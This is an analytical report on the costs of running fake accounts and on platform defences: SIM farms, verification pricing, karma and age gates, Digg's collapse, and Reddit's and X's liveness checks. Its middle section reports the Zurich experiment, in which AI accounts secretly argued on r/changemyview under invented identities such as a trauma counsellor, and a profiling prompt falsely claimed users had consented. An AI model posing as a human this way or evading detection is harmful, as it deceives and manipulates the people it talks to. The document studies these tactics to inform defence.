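Making verification more expensive may raise costs for honest newcomers rather than for operators of fake accounts. In the model, an honest newcomer needs one account and buys the cheapest single verification, which is a 14-cent code when SIM cards cost 42 cents. An operator who needs 60 accounts spends less by buying 12 SIM cards, at a total cost of $5.38. Maleki and colleagues calculate how several changes would affect the newcomer and the operator, allowing the operator to switch to a cheaper option after each change.

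| Change | Added cost of 60 fake accounts | Added cost of one honest account |
|---|---|---|
| Codes cost 1 cent more | None | 1 cent |
| SIM cards cost 1 cent more | 12 cents | None |
| Each account costs 1 cent more in other ways | 60 cents | 1 cent |
| Limit of four accounts per number | $1.26 | None |
| Limit of three accounts per number | $3.36 | None |

A higher code price doesn't affect the operator, who isn't buying codes. A limit of three accounts per number removes the advantage of sharing, because a 42-cent card then costs 14 cents per account, the same as a code. Raising the other costs of an account could achieve most of this effect, but it would be much harder on honest users. Reducing the defender's overestimate from a factor of 1.6 to 1.2 this way would raise the cost of an honest account from 15 cents to 34.

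The result for codes depends on the operator and the honest user buying different things, which isn't always the case. The market that COTSI tracks exists because many operators buy codes one at a time, and they pay any price rise in full. Most honest newcomers already have a phone number and buy nothing. A stricter rule is most likely to burden people who have no number, or whose only number is of a type the platform stops accepting.

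Limiting the number of accounts per phone number also has drawbacks. A family that shares one phone may need several accounts. To enforce the limit, a platform must keep a record of which accounts belong to which number. Phone companies also reassign old numbers, so a new customer could inherit one that has already reached its limit. Google says it limits accounts per number but doesn't publish the figure.

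A limit on one platform also doesn't stop sellers from reusing a number on other platforms, a problem Maleki and colleagues leave for later work. If a platform accepts only one account per number, a seller can still use that number once on each of several hundred others and split the cost of the card among customers. Even a perfectly enforced limit only restores the price the defender intended, which was $8.74 for 60 accounts in the 2014 example.

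### Cheap upkeep makes the code matter more

A model can't produce a phone number, so even heavily automated personas need verification codes from another source. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes CHATTERBOX, a system that uses AI personas on social media to engage with scammers and study them. The researchers generated usernames, passwords, profiles and synthetic selfies for the personas, but had to get a phone number and a code for every account from an outside service. Although SIM farms would still need SIM cards, AI might make the farms easier to run. Muncaster (2026), in *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*, reports a warning to that effect from Human Security, a company that sells protection against such fraud.

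The table applies COTSI's prices to the account from the first section, which posts 300 comments a month and has a 2% chance of being removed each day. Monthly upkeep is $66 with a human worker and 38 cents with GPT-6 Luna. The price of a verification code is multiplied by 1.6 to cover replacements for removed accounts.

| Country of the number | Monthly cost with a worker | Monthly cost with Luna | Share of the Luna cost that goes on codes |
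|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $73.89 | $8.26 | 95% |
| Australia | $71.18 | $5.56 | 93% |
| United States | $66.42 | $0.79 | 53% |
| United Kingdom | $66.16 | $0.54 | 30% |
| Russia (before the withdrawal) | $66.13 | $0.50 | 25% |

Verifying an account with a Japanese code instead of a British one would have made it only 12% more expensive when workers ran the accounts, but makes it about 15 times as expensive when Luna runs them. SIM rules that hardly affected a troll farm's costs can now determine most of the cost of an account.

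Expensive phone numbers also make detection more valuable, because the operator must buy a new code each time the platform removes an account. If a platform doubles its detection rate from 2% to 4% a day, the expected monthly cost of a fake account rises by $2.96 with Japanese numbers but by only 6 cents with British ones.

However, the operator chooses which country's numbers to buy. Japan's rules can protect a WhatsApp group where members expect to see Japanese numbers, but they don't protect a Facebook discussion about Japan from accounts registered elsewhere. On platforms that hide the number, the operator can buy from whichever accepted country has the lowest price. Platforms could partly address this by showing where an account is registered, which the Cambridge team recommends and X has begun to do, but the team also found that many sellers offer ways around such labels.

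### Laws and raids against SIM farms

The United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to possess or supply a SIM farm without a legitimate reason. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, although the University of Cambridge's announcement of the index dates it a year earlier. Jackson (2026), in *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*, describes a SIM farm as a device that can use five or more SIM cards at once or interchangeably, and quotes the fraud minister's statement in November that the ban was in force. Some businesses have legitimate uses for these devices, and the Home Office gives guidance on those uses in *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026).

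The first results concern fraud more than fake accounts. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) describes an operation in which a mobile network shared intelligence with police, who made eight arrests and recovered more than a million stolen payment card details. A National Crime Agency official said that SIM farms also let criminals create "huge numbers of fake online accounts", but the announcement includes no count of fake accounts prevented by the operation.

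Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, fined the number provider Tismi £437,500 for failing to prevent scammers from misusing its numbers (Jackson, 2026, *Ofcom fines Tismi £437,500 for failure to prevent misuse*). Such fines give providers a reason to check who is buying in bulk, and could make virtual numbers scarcer. Ofcom also requires mobile networks to limit volumes on pay-as-you-go cards to make mass texting harder (Mobile News, *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators*). This will probably do less about fake accounts, because a card used for verification mostly receives texts and could stay well below a limit on sending them.

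In October 2025, police in several European countries seized 1,200 SIM boxes and 40,000 active cards in an operation that Europol called SIMCARTEL (Security Affairs, *SIMCARTEL operation*). TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* links the network to more than 49 million accounts, or over 1,200 for each seized card. The true ratio is likely to be lower, because the network had probably used and discarded many other cards, but the figures still suggest that sellers spread the cost of each card over many accounts.

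Sellers can also buy SIM cards in other countries. In the same month, Lithuanian police seized about 75,000 SIM cards issued by various international operators. The suspects had allegedly travelled around Europe to buy them, according to Vilnius police's *Vilnius Criminal Police Operation Strikes SIM Box Network*. A country's strict rules therefore protect its own numbers but don't cut off the supply of foreign ones.

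Penalties for running a bot farm can be light compared with how long the farm operates. InternetUA's *У Києві засудили творця масштабної ботоферми на SIM-картах Kyivstar, Vodafone і lifecell* (2026) reports that a man in Kyiv rented Ukrainian phone numbers to a Russian online service from 2020 to 2024 and received a suspended three-year sentence after a plea agreement.

The Russian law has had the clearest effect on the market so far. Sellers stopped offering Russian numbers altogether after it, though those based in Russia continued to offer numbers from other countries. The reports on the British and European operations include counts of arrests, cards and stolen data but no prices from before and after, which COTSI could supply. To test the effect of the British ban, researchers could compare the price of UK codes with prices in similar countries over the same months. Otherwise, a worldwide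 change in demand could look like an effect of the law.

### Identity checks for SIM cards

The Cambridge team wants governments to enforce identity checks on SIM cards, as Min reports in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*. An operator would then need people willing to register cards. This is credential renting, in which a real person lets someone else use a credential that was honestly issued to them. Thirteen people in Singapore allegedly received between $10 and $30, presumably in Singapore dollars, for each card they registered, according to AsiaOne's *13 individuals to be charged for providing fraudulently registered SIM cards* (2026).

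A registered SIM card costs much more than 10 cents, and it also leaves a name for police to trace. But one card can verify many accounts. If a seller pays $20 for a card and uses it on 100 platforms, the registration adds 20 cents to each code. Identity checks on SIM cards therefore work best with limits on reuse, and a limit that covers only one platform would not prevent most of that reuse.

A platform could instead ask for identity documents, which would raise the price of a fake account further. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Web fraud enters a new age* that complete synthetic identities that can pass banks' customer checks were on sale from about $200. At that price, 60 accounts with separate identities would cost $12,000, far too much for an operator who values a vote at $1,000. It might still be worthwhile for someone planning a large fraud, who could also use each identity at several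 institutions.

Where the law requires identity documents for a SIM card, people without them can't legally register a number, and may then lose access to every service that requires a verification code. An operator of fake accounts can pay someone else to register. COTSI would record the resulting rise in code prices, but it doesn't measure how many people the rule shuts out. A service could offer these people another way in, such as an in-person check or a voucher from a local organisation. If that route is cheaper per account than a registered SIM card, operators will use it too, so it would have to take real effort for every account, including those of honest applicants.

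## Account age and karma: the r/changemyview experiment

A verified phone number gets an account admitted, but many communities withhold some rights until the account is a few days or weeks old, has made enough contributions, or has earned enough approval from other members.

Reddit, a network of discussion forums called subreddits, gives each account a karma score, which rises when other users vote up its posts and comments. Volunteer moderators can set the minimum karma needed to post in their own subreddit. According to *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* (2025), smaller communities may require 50 points and the largest often require well over 1,000, and subreddits tend to tighten their rules as they grow. Users can therefore post to a small audience almost freely but have to earn other users' approval before they can reach a large one.

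Wikipedia counts edits instead of votes. Under its user access levels, a registered account gains rights automatically once it is more than four days old and has made ten edits, and gains more at 30 days and 500 edits. Some articles accept edits only from accounts past the second threshold. Even this strict requirement does not limit each person to one account. According to Wikipedia's rough guide to extended confirmed protection, administrators can also grant this status by hand, usually to a legitimate second account of someone who already has it.

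Passing a low karma threshold takes more patience than skill. In *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), researchers who wanted bots to reply to climate change denial on Reddit first had to make five accounts look credible. They posted regularly in video game subreddits and earned about 100 karma points per account in a few weeks, enough to pass a threshold of 50 but far short of 1,000.

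### Why newcomers have to pay dues

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) explains why communities treat newcomers this way. In its model, members meet in random pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets one point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets two points and the victim loses one. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see what each name has done, and a fixed share of members leaves after every round.

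When names are permanent, members can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. A member who cheats gets two points instead of the one point for cooperating. In the next round the cheat's partner retaliates, and a cheat who wants to return to good standing has to cooperate anyway and gets −1 instead of 1. Because of this two-point loss, cheating brings no expected gain to anyone with at least an even chance of still being there for the next round.

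If new names are free, the cheat can return as a newcomer, find another trusting partner and take two points every round. Members can prevent this by imposing dues, which means that established members cheat newcomers in their first round and newcomers accept it. Changing names then sets a cheat back two points, which is more than cheating gains. But honest newcomers lose the same two points, because nobody can distinguish them from a cheat who has changed names.

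A gentler rule would be to distrust newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated. This stops working when a few members cheat by accident or because they enjoy causing trouble. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community where this happens at a small but steady rate, no stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation than distrusting every newcomer.

They also consider charging for entry. A fee lets members trust newcomers at once, but it excludes people who would gain little from joining. A deliberately tedious registration process deters people in a similar way, but it wastes everyone's time, whereas someone receives the money from a fee. They prefer a certificate that gives each person one irreplaceable pseudonym per community, an early design for proof of personhood.

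Designers still start newcomers at a disadvantage when they cannot limit each participant to one name. Prost describes an older reputation system, Sporas, that gives newcomers the minimum score so that changing identity never raises a participant's score. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes something similar for knowledge bases that AI agents write together: new agents get the minimum voting weight, cannot review others' work, and have their contributions checked more closely. Johnson also notes that a ban has few social consequences for an agent.

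Age and karma gates require newcomers to put in time and work. Friedman and Resnick's model assumes this burden is the same for every player, but that assumption fails when some people write their comments in the evening and others use a model to generate them for a fraction of a cent each. Requirements strict enough to deter people who use a model may drive away those who write their own comments. An experiment on Reddit gives some idea of how easily AI-run accounts can meet such requirements.

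### What the Zurich researchers did

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a subreddit with 3.8 million users. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider or modify their view, they award its writer a "delta".

The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a largely automated process. A model first excluded posts that could not be answered with knowledge from before 2024. The system then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions:

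- In the generic condition, the models saw only the post's title and text.
- In the personalised condition, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The models writing the reply received these guesses.
- In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on past comments that had earned deltas.

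For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a model picked one through a knockout tournament. An account posted the winning reply after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

The model searched the histories of people who had not consented to this. The profiling prompt stated that they had given informed consent and that privacy was not a concern, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

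The accounts also used invented personas, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to *META*, the subreddit moderators' announcement to members (CMV Mod Team, 2025). *How Far Did They Go?* used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments. The account claimed an identity for itself in 43% of them and referred to the identity of the other person or of a group in 46%. About 65% appealed to personal experience, which the models that wrote the comments did not have.

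### How often the accounts changed someone's view

The draft compares the three conditions with human comments that replied directly to a post.

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.7% | 2–3% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |

The personal details made hardly any difference. If the three groups were about the same size, the gap between 16.8% and 18.0% amounts to two deltas. In earlier work, Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring added little, but the draft cites other studies in which it made models significantly more persuasive. A model trained to sound like the community did worse than the same model without that training.

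The comparison with humans is less certain. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but dropped those that users later deleted, which left 478. Even if none of the dropped posts had produced a delta, about 6.6% of all the AI comments would have earned one, more than twice the human rate. However, a fair comparison would also have to treat deleted posts the same way for humans. The human average also includes careless one-line replies, while each AI comment was the best of 16 and had passed a human reviewer. In the draft, the researchers partly address this by ranking the AI against individual users. The personalised condition beat 98% of experts, defined as frequent commenters who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

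Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* criticises the study for having no controls for bots, trolls or the way the delta system works. Some of the posters the AI persuaded may have been bots themselves. Posters also give up nothing by awarding a delta, and may award one after conceding only a small point. Unlike the volunteers in laboratory studies, these posters did not know they were in an experiment, but they had asked strangers to change their minds. The results are therefore better evidence on whether a hidden AI can take part successfully in a debate than on whether it can persuade people who did not want a debate.

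### How the experiment came to light

According to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, the researchers launched 34 accounts. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, and the other 13 continued. A shadow-banned account can still read the subreddit, but other members no longer see its posts. Ho gives a total of about 1,700 comments, while the archive that the moderators later released contains 1,532 from 33 accounts.

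Reddit caught most of the accounts without discovering the experiment. The researchers revealed it on 17 March 2025, after they had finished, by sending the moderators an explanation, a draft of their results and a list of accounts. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that neither the company nor the moderators had known beforehand. The moderators complained to the university and then told their members on 26 April.

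The moderators' complaint asked the university to advise against publication, review how it had approved the study, apologise publicly, and require researchers to get moderators' permission before similar work. The moderators also objected that the researchers had switched from the authorised "values based arguments" to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again. The commission replied that it had investigated and given the principal investigator a formal warning. It said it had no legal power to stop publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal.

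The university later told 404 Media that its committee had advised the team in advance to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible, and follow the platform's rules. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* reports that this advice was not binding and that the researchers did not follow it.

The researchers argued that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and that malicious actors would not ask for consent. The moderators answered that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the subreddit's discussions, without experimenting on anyone. Such an offline test can compare arguments but cannot show whether a platform catches live accounts, though this limitation does not settle whether the experiment was justified. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for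 ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether the community can still serve its purpose if members no longer trust that they are talking to people.

By 30 April the researchers had decided not to publish. Reddit banned the remaining accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers apologised and permanently stopped using their data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. As a result, the persuasion rates come from a short draft rather than a published paper. The released archive contains the accounts' comments but not the model or condition that produced each one, so outsiders cannot use it to recalculate the rates in the table.

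### Karma as evidence of a human

The draft reports that the accounts earned more than 10,000 points of comment karma. If the 13 surviving accounts earned nearly all of it, they averaged about 770 points each, well above the thresholds of small subreddits and not far below those of the largest. Ho reports that these accounts posted 10 to 15 times a day, which must be their combined total, since 1,532 comments in four months is about 13 a day. Each account therefore posted roughly one comment a day and gained about six points from it. At that rate, an account would pass a 50-point threshold in eight days and a 1,000-point threshold in about five months.

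These accounts earned karma from the same comments that carried out the experiment, and an operator whose propaganda is well written would earn it the same way. Karma shows that readers liked what an account wrote. It was reasonable evidence of a human when only humans could write comments that people liked, but it was never evidence that two accounts belonged to different people.

The researchers also reported that no user had said they suspected that AI wrote the comments, but users who suspected this may have kept quiet on ordinary threads to avoid breaking the subreddit's Rule 3. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that members could discuss fake AI accounts in that thread without breaking the rule.

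Members' votes did not expose the accounts, but Reddit's systems or staff removed 21 of the 34. The reasons are not public, but Reddit might have detected the accounts from their text, a shared internet address or a suspicious sign-up pattern. A waiting period for new accounts gives the platform more time to detect such accounts, whichever method it uses.

### The cost of an aged account

The cost formula in the first section assumed that an operator could replace a removed account and continue immediately. Under an age rule, each replacement must go through the full waiting period, so the operator needs some accounts that survive that long.

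Let a be the entry price, u the upkeep per day, T the wait in days, and h the detection rate, treated here as a constant risk that acts continuously. After t days, a share e^(−ht) of the accounts remains. To have one left at the end, the operator must start with e^(hT) of them on average, and must pay the entry price for each. Upkeep stops when the platform removes an account, so the operator pays u each day for only those that remain. Adding up these payments over the wait gives:

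cost of one surviving account = a × e^(hT) + u × (e^(hT) − 1)/h

The table sets a to $0.26, the average price of a US phone verification. The other inputs are illustrative. Upkeep is 50 cents a day for a paid worker and half a cent a day for a model. Each amount would buy about four comments a day at the rates in the first section, using the upper end of Cyber Front Z's pay for the worker and GPT-6 Luna's prices for the model.

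| Detection rate per day | Worker, 30-day wait | Model, 30-day wait | Model, 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15.26 | $0.41 | $0.56 |
| 1% | $17.84 | $0.53 | $0.88 |
| 7% | $53.31 | $2.64 | $22.03 |
| 10% | $100.65 | $6.18 | $125.01 |

When workers ran the accounts, a 30-day wait was expensive even if the platform never caught anyone. At a 1% detection rate, aging the 60 accounts that swung the vote in the first section would cost about $1,070 with workers, slightly more than the $1,000 the vote was worth, and $32 with a model. The operator can age all 60 at once, so aging a larger network takes no longer.

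The waiting period now works mainly by giving the platform time to find and remove fake accounts. If a model runs the account and the platform detects nothing, extending the wait from 30 to 60 days adds 15 cents to the cost of an account. At a detection rate of 10% a day, the same extension multiplies the cost by 20, because only about one account in 400 lasts 60 days, compared with about one in 20 that lasts 30.

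This makes the assumption of a constant detection rate important, and the Zurich accounts do not fit it, since Reddit seems to have caught them early or not at all. The experiment lost 21 of its 34 accounts in 14 days, a rate of about 7% a day. At that rate, probably none of the other 13 would have lasted until March, but all were still active when the moderators published their list in late April.

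If detection works like that, a longer wait adds very little to an attacker's costs. Suppose 13 of every 34 accounts survive the first two weeks and the platform never removes the rest. An aged account costs about 88 cents after 30 days and $1.18 after 90. If the platform instead kept removing 7% of accounts a day, the 90-day account would cost about $180. A platform should check whether it still finds fakes among accounts several weeks old before it lengthens a wait.

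An age rule without an activity requirement may also give detectors little behaviour to examine, because an operator can leave an account idle at almost no cost. Wikipedia's 500-edit rule avoids this problem. If an edit took as much work as a comment, 500 edits would cost $30 to $70 with workers but only about 63 cents with Luna, so here too the price no longer deters anyone. But the rule still gives other editors and automated tools 500 edits to inspect for mistakes, shared habits and signs of a common operator.

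The model's cost of half a cent a day doesn't include human review. The Zurich team had a researcher read every comment, and the median comment was 226 words, which takes about a minute to read. At the first section's wage of $3.80 an hour, reviewing one comment a day adds 6 cents to daily upkeep. With a 1% detection rate, that raises the price of a 30-day account from 53 cents to about $2.60. An operator who trusts the model enough to skip the review saves most of that.

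### What honest newcomers pay, and the trade in old accounts

Honest newcomers also have to wait thirty days. Maintaining an account for that long with a model costs an operator 15 cents, but a person who has a question today loses the chance to ask it in time. The rule is hardest on people who open a new account for privacy, for example to discuss an illness. Friedman and Resnick point out that support forums for diseases such as AIDS could not function without some anonymity. They also describe a group for parents of premature babies that began checking members' stories after an impostor joined. The atmosphere of suspicion put some newcomers off.

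Better detection can also harm honest users. If a detector wrongly removes only 0.1% of honest accounts a day, it will have removed about 3% of them after 30 days and nearly 6% after 60. A community can reduce the harm by restricting only the features that new accounts could use to do damage. It might let them post immediately but not vote, or have a moderator review their first posts. Reviewing posts gives volunteer moderators more work, and AI-run accounts could easily send them more posts than they can read.

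An operator can avoid the wait by buying an aged account from someone else. If sellers compete, the price should fall towards the cost of producing an account, perhaps 53 cents where detection is weak. It may fall further, because someone leaving a site already has an aged account and may accept any payment. The cost of passing an age gate is therefore the lower of the cost of ageing an account and the price of buying one.

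Friedman and Resnick mention economic models by Steven Tadelis in which people buy and sell names. One of these models suggests that the trade has a benefit, because members who can sell a good name when they leave have a reason to behave well until then. For Sybil defence the trade is mostly harmful, because the platform has spent the waiting period observing the seller. An honest seller would have passed every check, but that record doesn't show how the buyer will behave.

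Some designers try to prevent this by making reputation non-transferable, as Prost does in a proposed network for scientific publishing. This can stop members from moving a score to another identity, but not from handing over the password or cryptographic key that controls the original one. A platform could restart the wait when an account's device, location and habits all change at once. Bought accounts would then be less useful, but some people who had moved abroad and replaced their phone would also have to wait again.

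## Human checks on suspicion at Digg, Reddit and X

Waiting periods and karma rules put the same burden on every newcomer. A platform can instead ask for a sign that a human is present only when an account behaves like a bot. Reddit announced a check of this kind in March 2026, and X followed in October. Digg, a much smaller site that relaunched in January, relied on bans and detection tools and closed within two months.

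### Digg's two months

Digg users posted links and voted on them, much as Reddit users do. In 2025, Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back with Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian, and the new site opened to the public on 14 January 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). The company expected bots. It had planned to combine several signs of authentic behaviour, and perhaps to require proof of owning a product to join certain communities, according to 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*.

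Spammers came to Digg within hours, having noticed that Google still gave weight to its links. A post there could lift another website in search results even if nobody on Digg read it. Chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote that Digg had banned tens of thousands of accounts, using its own tools and those of outside vendors, and that "none of it was enough". He wrote that a community platform has lost its foundation if it can't trust its votes and comments.

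In the 13 March announcement, Mezzell gave a second cause, which Singh reports in *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge*: Digg had failed to find a market against established platforms. People prefer a forum that others already use, which favours Reddit however many bots there are. Outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed, and a company that is closing has some reason to stress the one it couldn't control. The number of bans doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves out the fake accounts that Digg missed.

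The two causes probably made each other worse. If 30,000 fake accounts get past the defences of a site with 100,000 honest users, 23% of its accounts are fake. Reddit had 121.4 million daily users at the end of 2025, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), so the same 30,000 would be about one account in 4,000 there. Fakes can easily outvote the few honest users of a new site, and the spoiled votes then give newcomers less reason to stay.

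Digg returned in May as a ranking of AI news. According to *Digg Returns With a New Mission*, the site has dropped user discussion and instead tracks which stories prominent AI figures and communities are talking about on X. This change removes the votes that the bots attacked and also avoids competing with Reddit, so it doesn't show whether bots or competition mattered more.

### Reddit's checks and labels

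In 2025, after the Zurich experiment, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote that Reddit would need to know whether a user was human, but never wanted to know their name, as Social Media Today reported. Under the policy he announced on 25 March 2026, Reddit challenges an account only if it shows signs of automation, and may restrict the account if it fails.

One of those signs is how quickly an account tries to write or post, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). Reddit started with passkeys and Face ID, which run on the user's device (Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*). It was also considering fingerprint scans, PIN entry and outside biometric services such as World ID. Reddit accepts government ID only where the law requires it, as in the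 United Kingdom, Australia and some US states, and Huffman called this the least secure, least private and least preferred option.

Bots that follow Reddit's rules get a label instead. From 31 March, their profiles carry one of two labels, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). "Developer Platform App" marks software built with Reddit's own tools, and "App" marks other automated accounts that developers have registered or Reddit has identified. An operator who wants to deceive people has no reason to register. The label helps mainly by giving honest developers a way to declare their bots, which makes unlabeled automation more suspicious.

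A volunteer moderator who uses a script for repetitive work might receive Reddit's App label even if they write every comment themselves. Reddit therefore encourages people to keep separate accounts for automation and personal use. This is sensible, but it means that owning two accounts is not in itself a sign of abuse, and any rule of one account per person would need an exception for people who follow this advice.

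Most of Reddit's enforcement happens without a challenge. It removes about 100,000 accounts a day, often before anyone sees their posts. PPC Land corrected its report to say that these removals were a long-standing practice, not an escalation. According to a later PPC Land report (2026), Huffman wrote in June that Reddit's systems blocked up to 23 million spam views and revoked nearly two million votes a day. Reddit also reported catching roughly 25,000 posts and comments a day. If those items account for all the blocked views, they would otherwise have averaged about 920 views each.

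Reddit revoked about 80 votes for every post or comment it caught. A vote contains no text, so a detector has to rely on its timing, the account that cast it and what else that account supported. An account that only votes is also cheap to maintain without AI, because it doesn't have to write anything.

Reddit also reported that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%. According to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026), the figure compares January to March 2026 with the previous three months, while Social Media Today describes a fall over a year. Either way, the period ended within a week of the March announcement, so the new checks can't explain much of the improvement.

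### X's liveness checks

X deleted 42,000 chatbot accounts in July, and its head of product, Nikita Bier, objected to people using AI to engage with users "without a human in the loop" (The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026). In August it identified and removed a network of 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, only about 200 of which had posted the campaign against AI data centres that made the news (TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*).

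In October, X introduced a new check that works much like Reddit's. When X's systems detect activity that suggests a bot, X asks the user to submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, according to *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026). X also plans to let people wave a hand in front of the camera, which Hutchinson suggests could be less intrusive.

### What a user proves by passing

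A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that a device or password manager creates for one account. The site keeps the public key and the user keeps the private one. At login, the site sends a random number, the user unlocks the private key with a face, fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the number. The site then checks the signature against the public key. A match proves control of the private key, and usually of a device that holds it. PPC Land notes that a passkey is only a probable sign that a human took part and does not prove individuality.

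That gap comes from the way passkeys protect privacy. Each account has its own key pair, so websites can't use the keys to track a person. For the same reason, 60 passkeys on one phone look to Reddit much like 60 passkeys on 60 phones.

With Face ID or Touch ID, the phone itself compares a face or fingerprint with one stored earlier, and the website receives only the result. A successful unlock shows that someone enrolled on that phone is present, but not who they are or whether they unlocked the same phone for another account a minute before.

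A genuine selfie video shows that a living person was in front of the camera. To find out whether that person has other accounts, the platform would have to compare the face with those from earlier checks, so it would have to keep some record of them. Meta's system checks faces without doing this. According to Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?*, it turns a video selfie and the photos on a user's profile into numerical descriptions, compares them, and then deletes them. This can show that a face belongs with one account, but it doesn't search for the same face on others.

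| Check | What a pass shows | Can one person pass for 60 accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey | The user controls the account's key | Yes |
| Face or fingerprint unlock | Someone enrolled on the device is present | Yes |
| Selfie video | A live face is present, unless the video is synthetic | Yes, unless the platform compares faces between accounts |
| Government ID | The user can present a valid document | Yes, unless the checker looks for repeated documents |

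None of these checks shows who wrote the text. Reddit accepts this openly. Using AI to write posts doesn't break its sitewide rules, though individual communities can forbid it, and Huffman said the aim was to ensure that a live human is behind each account. Bier objects to automated replies that no human supervises, but a liveness check can't detect those either, because a person could pass it in the morning and let an agent write replies for the rest of the day.

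Passing a check is also cheap for an operator with some staff. At the $3.80 an hour from the first section, a check that takes a worker one minute costs about 6 cents, or $3.80 for all 60 accounts in the example vote. Replacing a banned account may cost more. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found new Reddit accounts on sale in November for about 9 cents, and accounts from 2022 for about 56 cents. An operator would therefore rather face a check than a ban, and a platform that replaced bans with checks that workers can pass would make fake accounts cheaper to run. Reddit says it still removes accounts it is sure about and keeps the checks for ambiguous ones.

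The checks are more effective against networks that run without staff. A thousand accounts, each with a 2% daily chance of a challenge, would face about 20 checks a day. Passing them would take only 20 minutes, but somebody would have to be available to do it, whereas an agent could otherwise run the network alone.

### Puzzles and synthetic faces

For years, the usual way to test for a human was a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025) tested web-browsing agents on 20 types of modern CAPTCHA. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. Every agent did much worse, and the most expensive one solved 5%. Agents have improved so much since then that a defender shouldn't rely on this gap.

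*HLL* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests agents in conditions closer to those of a real website. An agent sees a verification page, clicks or types, sees the result and continues until it submits an answer or runs out of steps. A correct answer is enough in the simplest setting, but in the hardest the agent must also pass tests of how it reached the answer, based on a record of its actions. An agent's score on puzzles alone can overstate how often it would pass a website's checks, because the site may reject a correct answer if the clicks leading up to it look mechanical.

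Even a puzzle that no model could solve would add little to Sybil defence, because operators could pay people to solve it. At the 2013 and 2014 prices that Maleki and colleagues used, an email account and a solved puzzle together cost 0.57 cents, so models can save an operator at most that much per account. Puzzles also shut out some real users. People failed 6.7% of the time in *Open CaptchaWorld*. At that rate, a platform that gave a million real users one puzzle each, with no second attempt, would turn away 67,000 of them.

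A selfie video check relies on the fact that a model has no body, but a model can generate a video of one. *Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) defines the task as deciding whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person at the sensor. A stricter test usually accepts fewer attacks but rejects more real people. Outsiders can't tell how much protection X's test gives without both error rates, measured against current synthetic video. Fadilpašić reported an asking price of about $200 for synthetic identities that pass banks' checks, which suggests that some attacks succeed, but not how often.

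The number of attempts matters as much as the error rate. If a test accepts 5% of synthetic videos and allows three independent attempts, a fake has a 14% chance of passing, so about nine of 60 fake accounts would get through. With a 1% error rate, about two would. But if the platform allows only one attempt, more real people will fail because of poor light or an old camera.

### How many real users a platform challenges for each fake

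Reddit and X test only the accounts they already suspect, so how well the tests work depends first on their detectors. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 10,000 of them fake. Its detector flags 60% of the fakes and, by mistake, only 1% of the real accounts. The platform will then challenge more real users (9,900) than fakes (6,000), because real accounts outnumber fakes 99 to 1.

In general, if p is the share of accounts that are fake, s the share of fakes that the detector flags and f the share of real accounts that it flags:

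real users challenged per fake flagged = (1 − p) × f / (p × s)

The 60% is an assumption, but two cases suggest it is reasonable for Reddit. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the 34 Zurich accounts, or 62%. According to Novaknown, when Reddit banned 944 accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency in 2018, it said routine moderation had already removed 145 of the 282 that had earned any karma, or 51%. The second figure may be too high because it can't include accounts that neither the moderators nor the investigators found.

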